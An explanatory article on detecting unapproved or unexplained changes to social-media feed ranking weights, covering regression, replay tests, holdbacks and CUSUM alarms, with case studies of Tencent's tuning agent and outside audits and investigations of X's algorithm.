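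The agent also found seven items that users almost never saw, although their configured weights should apparently have put them first in 38.3% of about 12 million cases. Tencent's engineers had not designed the agent to look for such gaps. The engineers filed a repair request for the quota system, and the agent now shows the configured and effective weights side by side before every change.

The quota may have been sensible, for instance if a partner had paid for a fixed number of views. One person could have approved the quota and another the weight, without either knowing their combined effect.

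### Recovering several weights at once

Tencent could use simple division because it needed only one weight per item. A feed's score adds up several predictions, so the operator has to solve for all the weights together. Take the two posts from the earlier example with likes and comments, and suppose the log shows scores of 0.14 for A and 0.16 for B:

0.10a + 0.01b = 0.14

0.04a + 0.03b = 0.16

Here a is the weight on likes and b is the weight on comments. The only solution is a = 1 and b = 4. If the approved comment weight is 2, the live system is using twice the approved value.

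Real scores include rounding and other adjustments, so an operator would estimate the weights from thousands of posts using *regression*, which finds the weights that best fit all the scores. Multipliers can distort the estimates. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, so a regression on those posts alone would return weights of 0.75 and 1.5 instead of 1 and 2. The second weight is still twice the first, which suggests that a multiplier caused the difference and not an edit to one weight.

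Regression also fails if two predictions always rise and fall in the same proportion. If every post's predicted chance of a comment were exactly a tenth of its chance of a like, a like weight of 1 and a comment weight of 2 would give the same scores as a like weight of 1.1 and a comment weight of 1. The operator would need some posts with a different ratio to tell the two sets of weights apart.

### When the effect changes but the weights don't

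With weights of 1 and 2, post A leads post B by 0.12 to 0.10. Now suppose a retrained model doubles every comment prediction:

A = 0.10 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.14

B = 0.04 + 2 × 0.06 = 0.16

B now leads, as it would if someone had doubled the comment weight. But the logged predictions have doubled too, so a regression on them correctly returns weights of 1 and 2. The approval record, the settings and the live weights all agree.

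The operator can catch this by comparing the model's predictions with what users do. Suppose the new model predicts that 6% of viewers will comment on posts like B. If only 3% do, the new model is wrong, and comments have twice the influence they should. If 6% do, the old model was wrong, so the approver chose the weight using a forecast that understated its effect and should review that weight.

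A *replay* can detect both a changed formula and a changed model. The operator saves a set of past requests with the rankings they produced under the approved version, then runs them through the current system every night. It helps to do this in two ways:

- Put the saved predictions into the current formula. A different ranking means that a weight, a multiplier or the formula itself has changed.
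- Let the current model make new predictions from the saved data. If only this ranking differs, the model is responsible.

The test cases determine how small a change the rankings can reveal. Posts A and B swap places at a comment weight of 3, so this pair would not reveal an increase from 2 to 2.9. One pair that swaps at 1.9 and another that swaps at 2.1 would together reveal any increase or decrease of more than 5% from 2.

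Deliberate randomness can cause false alarms. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found an option in X's 2025 code that multiplies each weight by a random factor that changes daily for each user. The option is off by default. If X turned it on, a replay would have to use the same random numbers each time.

Tencent also uses replay to plan changes. It ran 8.44 million requests from one day through its software, which recommended new weights for several items. Staff adopted three of the recommendations, and over the next 14 days the results moved in the predicted direction. Tencent hasn't published how close the predicted gains were to the real ones, so this is better evidence that replay can predict the direction of a change's effect than that it can predict the size.

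### Users who stay on the approved version

Replay relies on recorded behavior, so it can't show how people respond to a changed feed. To measure that, an operator can keep a random 1% of users, called a *holdback*, on the last approved version. An election that doubles replies should do so in both groups, so if replies rise only among the other 99%, something in the newer version is probably responsible.

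With 10 million daily users, the holdback contains 100,000 people. If 20% of them normally write a reply on a given day, the standard error of that share is about 0.13 percentage points. A gap of half a percentage point would therefore be detectable within a day.

The operator has to decide whether to freeze only the weights in the holdback or the model as well. If the holdback keeps the old weights but receives each newly trained model, doubled comment predictions will affect both groups, and no gap will appear. Freezing the model too solves this, but an old model gets worse as topics and tastes change, so a gap will grow even without an unapproved change. The operator could start a new holdback every three months, using an approved version rather than whatever is live.

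A holdback reveals only the effects that someone measures. Twitter's internal A/B tests showed that people spent more time on the platform with its engagement-based ranking than with a chronological feed. A holdback that tracked only time spent would have missed what Milli and colleagues found in their 2025 audit: users only slightly preferred the tweets the engagement-based ranking chose, and were less likely to prefer its political tweets.

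### An alarm that adds up small shifts

An operator who waits for one extreme day can miss a modest shift for weeks. A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, adds up smaller deviations. Each day, software calculates how many standard deviations a metric is above its normal level. It calls this number z and updates

new sum = old sum + z − 0.5

with the sum never going below zero. The 0.5 is the *slack*, which keeps ordinary variation from building up. The alarm goes off when the sum passes a threshold, in this case 5. Suppose someone raises the reply weight without approval, and the gap in replies between the holdback and everyone else grows by 1.5 standard deviations on average:

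| Day | z | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 6.0 (alarm) |

A shift of 1.5 adds 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 a day on average, so the alarm typically goes off after five or six days. A rule that triggers only when a single day's value is more than three standard deviations above normal would take about 15 days to catch the same shift, with a similar rate of false alarms.

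If nothing changes and the daily values follow a bell curve, this alarm goes off by mistake about once in 930 days. The operator will usually want a second sum to detect decreases, and the two together give a false alarm about once in 465 days. With 30 unrelated metrics, there would be one about every two weeks. Raising the threshold to 8 would cut false alarms across all 30 to roughly one a year, but the alarm would take about nine days to catch a shift of 1.5.

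An approved tuner also moves metrics, so it will set off some alarms even when it makes only authorized changes. The alert should list recent weight changes and whether each was within its approved range. The person who receives it can then quickly dismiss a harmless case or ask whether the range is too wide.

Only a new sign-off should reset the normal level for these alarms. If the operator recalculated it after every tuner step, a slow drift would become normal without triggering an alarm, just as one lucky result became the next baseline in NetEase's KEEP ratchet.

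The slack also delays detection of slow drift. A lasting shift of 0.25 standard deviations is smaller than the slack, so the alarm would take about 140 days to catch it. The limit on total movement since the last sign-off should catch a drifting weight sooner, while a replay against the approved version is the better check for changes in the model.

### Test accounts on X

Outsiders normally can't see a feed's predictions, so they can't recover its weights by regression or replay its requests. Researchers studying the platform X have instead used test accounts, feeds donated by volunteers, and public counts of views and likes.

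A researcher controls whom a test account follows and what it clicks. If the account behaves the same way in May and June but sees a different feed, its behavior can't be the reason, though the posts other people wrote may have changed. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used test accounts during the 2024 US presidential election and focused on posts from accounts the viewer didn't follow. Bekavac and Mayer summarize its result as a right-leaning bias in the default feeds of new accounts.

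*Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) examined what German users would see if they followed comparable leading politicians from every party in parliament. Only 20% of the posts in the algorithmic feed came from accounts they followed. The most frequent accounts were those of Elon Musk, the American radio host Alex Jones, and two politicians from the far-right party AfD.

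This result could have occurred without a change to X's weights. Musk began to publicly support the AfD on December 20, 2024, and engagement with posts by its leader, Alice Weidel, jumped. A feed that favors popular posts would then have shown more of hers, even with the same weights.

### The July 2024 break in engagement with Musk's posts

In a 2024 preprint, Graham and Andrejevic, two media researchers in Australia, looked for a sudden change in how X treated Musk's account. They examined his posts from January 1 to October 25, 2024, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The X algorithm rewarded Elon Musk and Republicans*. They compared his views, likes and reposts with those of other prominent users, then compared a small group of Republican-leaning accounts with a small group of Democratic-leaning ones.

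The analysis looked back over the whole period, unlike a daily alarm, and found a *structural break*, a point where the pattern of engagement changes, around July 13, the day Musk endorsed Donald Trump. The Independent reported that views of Musk's posts then rose by 138% and reposts by 238%. The other accounts also gained, and *A study found that X's algorithm now loves two things* (2024) reported that the Republican-leaning ones got similar but smaller boosts.

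There was also an assassination attempt on Trump on July 13, so interest in political posts would have surged even without a change to the algorithm. Comparing Musk's account with others only partly controls for this, because the news probably raised interest in Musk, who had just joined the campaign, more than in most other users.

The reported increases fit this explanation. If both describe the same posts, reposts rose to 3.38 times their earlier level and views to 2.38 times, so reposts per view rose by about 42%. A boost that showed Musk's posts to a wider, less interested audience would normally lower that rate. The people who saw his posts were therefore probably more eager to share them than before, and an unchanged formula would have shown the posts to more people as a result.

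That doesn't rule out a boost. Graham and Andrejevic's abstract, reproduced in *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, describes a shift that affected every account in the study and suggests a platform-level change. There was also a precedent. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (2024) cites Platformer's 2023 report that Musk had created a special system to show people his tweets first. But Graham and Andrejevic had little data because X had cut off academics' access, and Tech Policy Press' *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* called their findings preliminary.

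### The August 2026 ragebait study

Feeds donated by users show more about how X selects posts. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds in September and October 2024, which let the researchers compare the posts X chose with those it could have chosen from the accounts each participant followed.

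One study measured how well the values in posts matched each user's own, on a scale from −1 to 1. Posts by followed accounts scored 0.302. The values that the algorithm amplified scored −0.150 (95% interval −0.169 to −0.132), with −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. In a second, preregistered study, the score was again negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037).

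The mismatch for Democrats is therefore fairly well established for that period, but little data supports its suspected cause, Democrats' replies to posts they dislike. Epstein and colleagues could analyze 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, and if that share applies to these 961, the difference between the parties in replying is based on about 65 replies.

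Epstein told Gault that X may simply have more right-wing content, or that Democrats may engage more often with posts they disagree with. He said he would need more research to find out (Gault, 2026, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*).

The study came out almost two years after the researchers collected the feeds, and it can't show whether X's weights changed before or since. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said X had adjusted the algorithm and that such content had fallen by an order of magnitude, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容* (2026). Outsiders would need a second round of donated feeds to check his claim.

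### What X's published code leaves out

Bekavac and Mayer examined the roughly 615,000 lines of code in the repository that X updated in September 2025. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the components behind it. In 13 places, code that runs depends on something X has not released, such as the ranking model. The code lists 30 ranking weights, all defaulting to 0.0, because X sets the real values elsewhere.

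The repository also contains old code that the 2025 feed no longer uses. This code refers to 36 settings that the release doesn't define. Anyone who didn't check whether the code still ran could mistake these settings for hidden controls, or mistake an edit to one of them for a change to the feed.

A weight can disappear from published code while its influence remains, as may have happened with X's paid checkmarks. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer applies those boosts, but the ranking model receives the checkmark as an input and may raise or lower scores because of it. An outsider who tracked only the published multipliers would conclude that X had removed the boost. Bekavac and Mayer suggest that researchers ask X to score matched posts with the checkmark switched on and off,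 which would be a small replay.

X has since published actual weights in a newer repository, which Bekavac and Mayer's audit didn't cover. Outsiders can now compare each public file with the next, as Mick does, but they can't compare the files with the weights on X's live servers. Musk pledged in 2023 to update the published code whenever the weights changed, but Social Media Today wrote that X never did so. Bekavac and Mayer count two substantive updates to the original repository, in July 2023 and September 2025, although Musk had said that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. They recommend that X publish the live values and release a new version whenever the system that users see changes.

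### An edit, an accident or the news?

In July 2026 X fixed a fault that may have filled people's main feeds with posts from accounts they didn't follow, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026). To a user, this fault would have looked the same as a deliberate decision to favor strangers' posts. Outsiders also can't tell whether it contributed to the low share of followed accounts in the German audit.

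Suppose a researcher's test accounts see the share of posts from strangers rise from 50% to 70% in a week. Several things could have happened:

- An engineer raised a multiplier, with or without sign-off.
- A tuner moved a weight within its approved range.
- A retrained model predicted more engagement with strangers' posts.
- A software fault removed posts that should have appeared.
- The followed accounts posted less that week.

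The researcher can check the last explanation by counting the followed accounts' posts. She can't distinguish between the others from the feed alone, and a change-point test would only add a probable date. Even if she could prove that a multiplier had changed, the feed wouldn't show who changed it or whether anyone had approved the change.

An announcement helps researchers date a change more than it helps them identify who approved it. In October 2026, Musk announced two changes to X's recommendation algorithm, which Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* described as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. Researchers can compare feeds from before and after that date, but they can't tell who at X reviewed the new weights or whether other changes went live in the same week.

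### What investigators can demand

The Digital Services Act lets authorities request records that researchers lack. In January 2025 the European Commission used it to request internal documents about X's recommender system and recent changes to it, and to order X to keep documents about future changes until the end of that year. The Act also lets approved researchers request non-public data.

The EU has so far fined X only once under this law, €120 million in December 2025. Bekavac and Mayer note that the fine covered the design of the checkmark, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not ranking. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the risks of Grok in the EU and extended an earlier one to cover X's recommender system, including its planned switch to ranking based on Grok.

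French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation in 2025 into the suspected manipulation of X's algorithm. X denied the allegations, called the investigation politically motivated and refused to hand over the algorithm. In February 2026 investigators searched X's Paris offices.

Documents could show who ordered a change and when. Investigators would also need X's internal rules, which X has not published, to decide whether the change was unapproved. If those rules let Musk set any weight himself, a boost he ordered for his own posts would count as approved. If X has no rule about who may change a weight, no approval is required, and investigators would have to show that the change broke a law.
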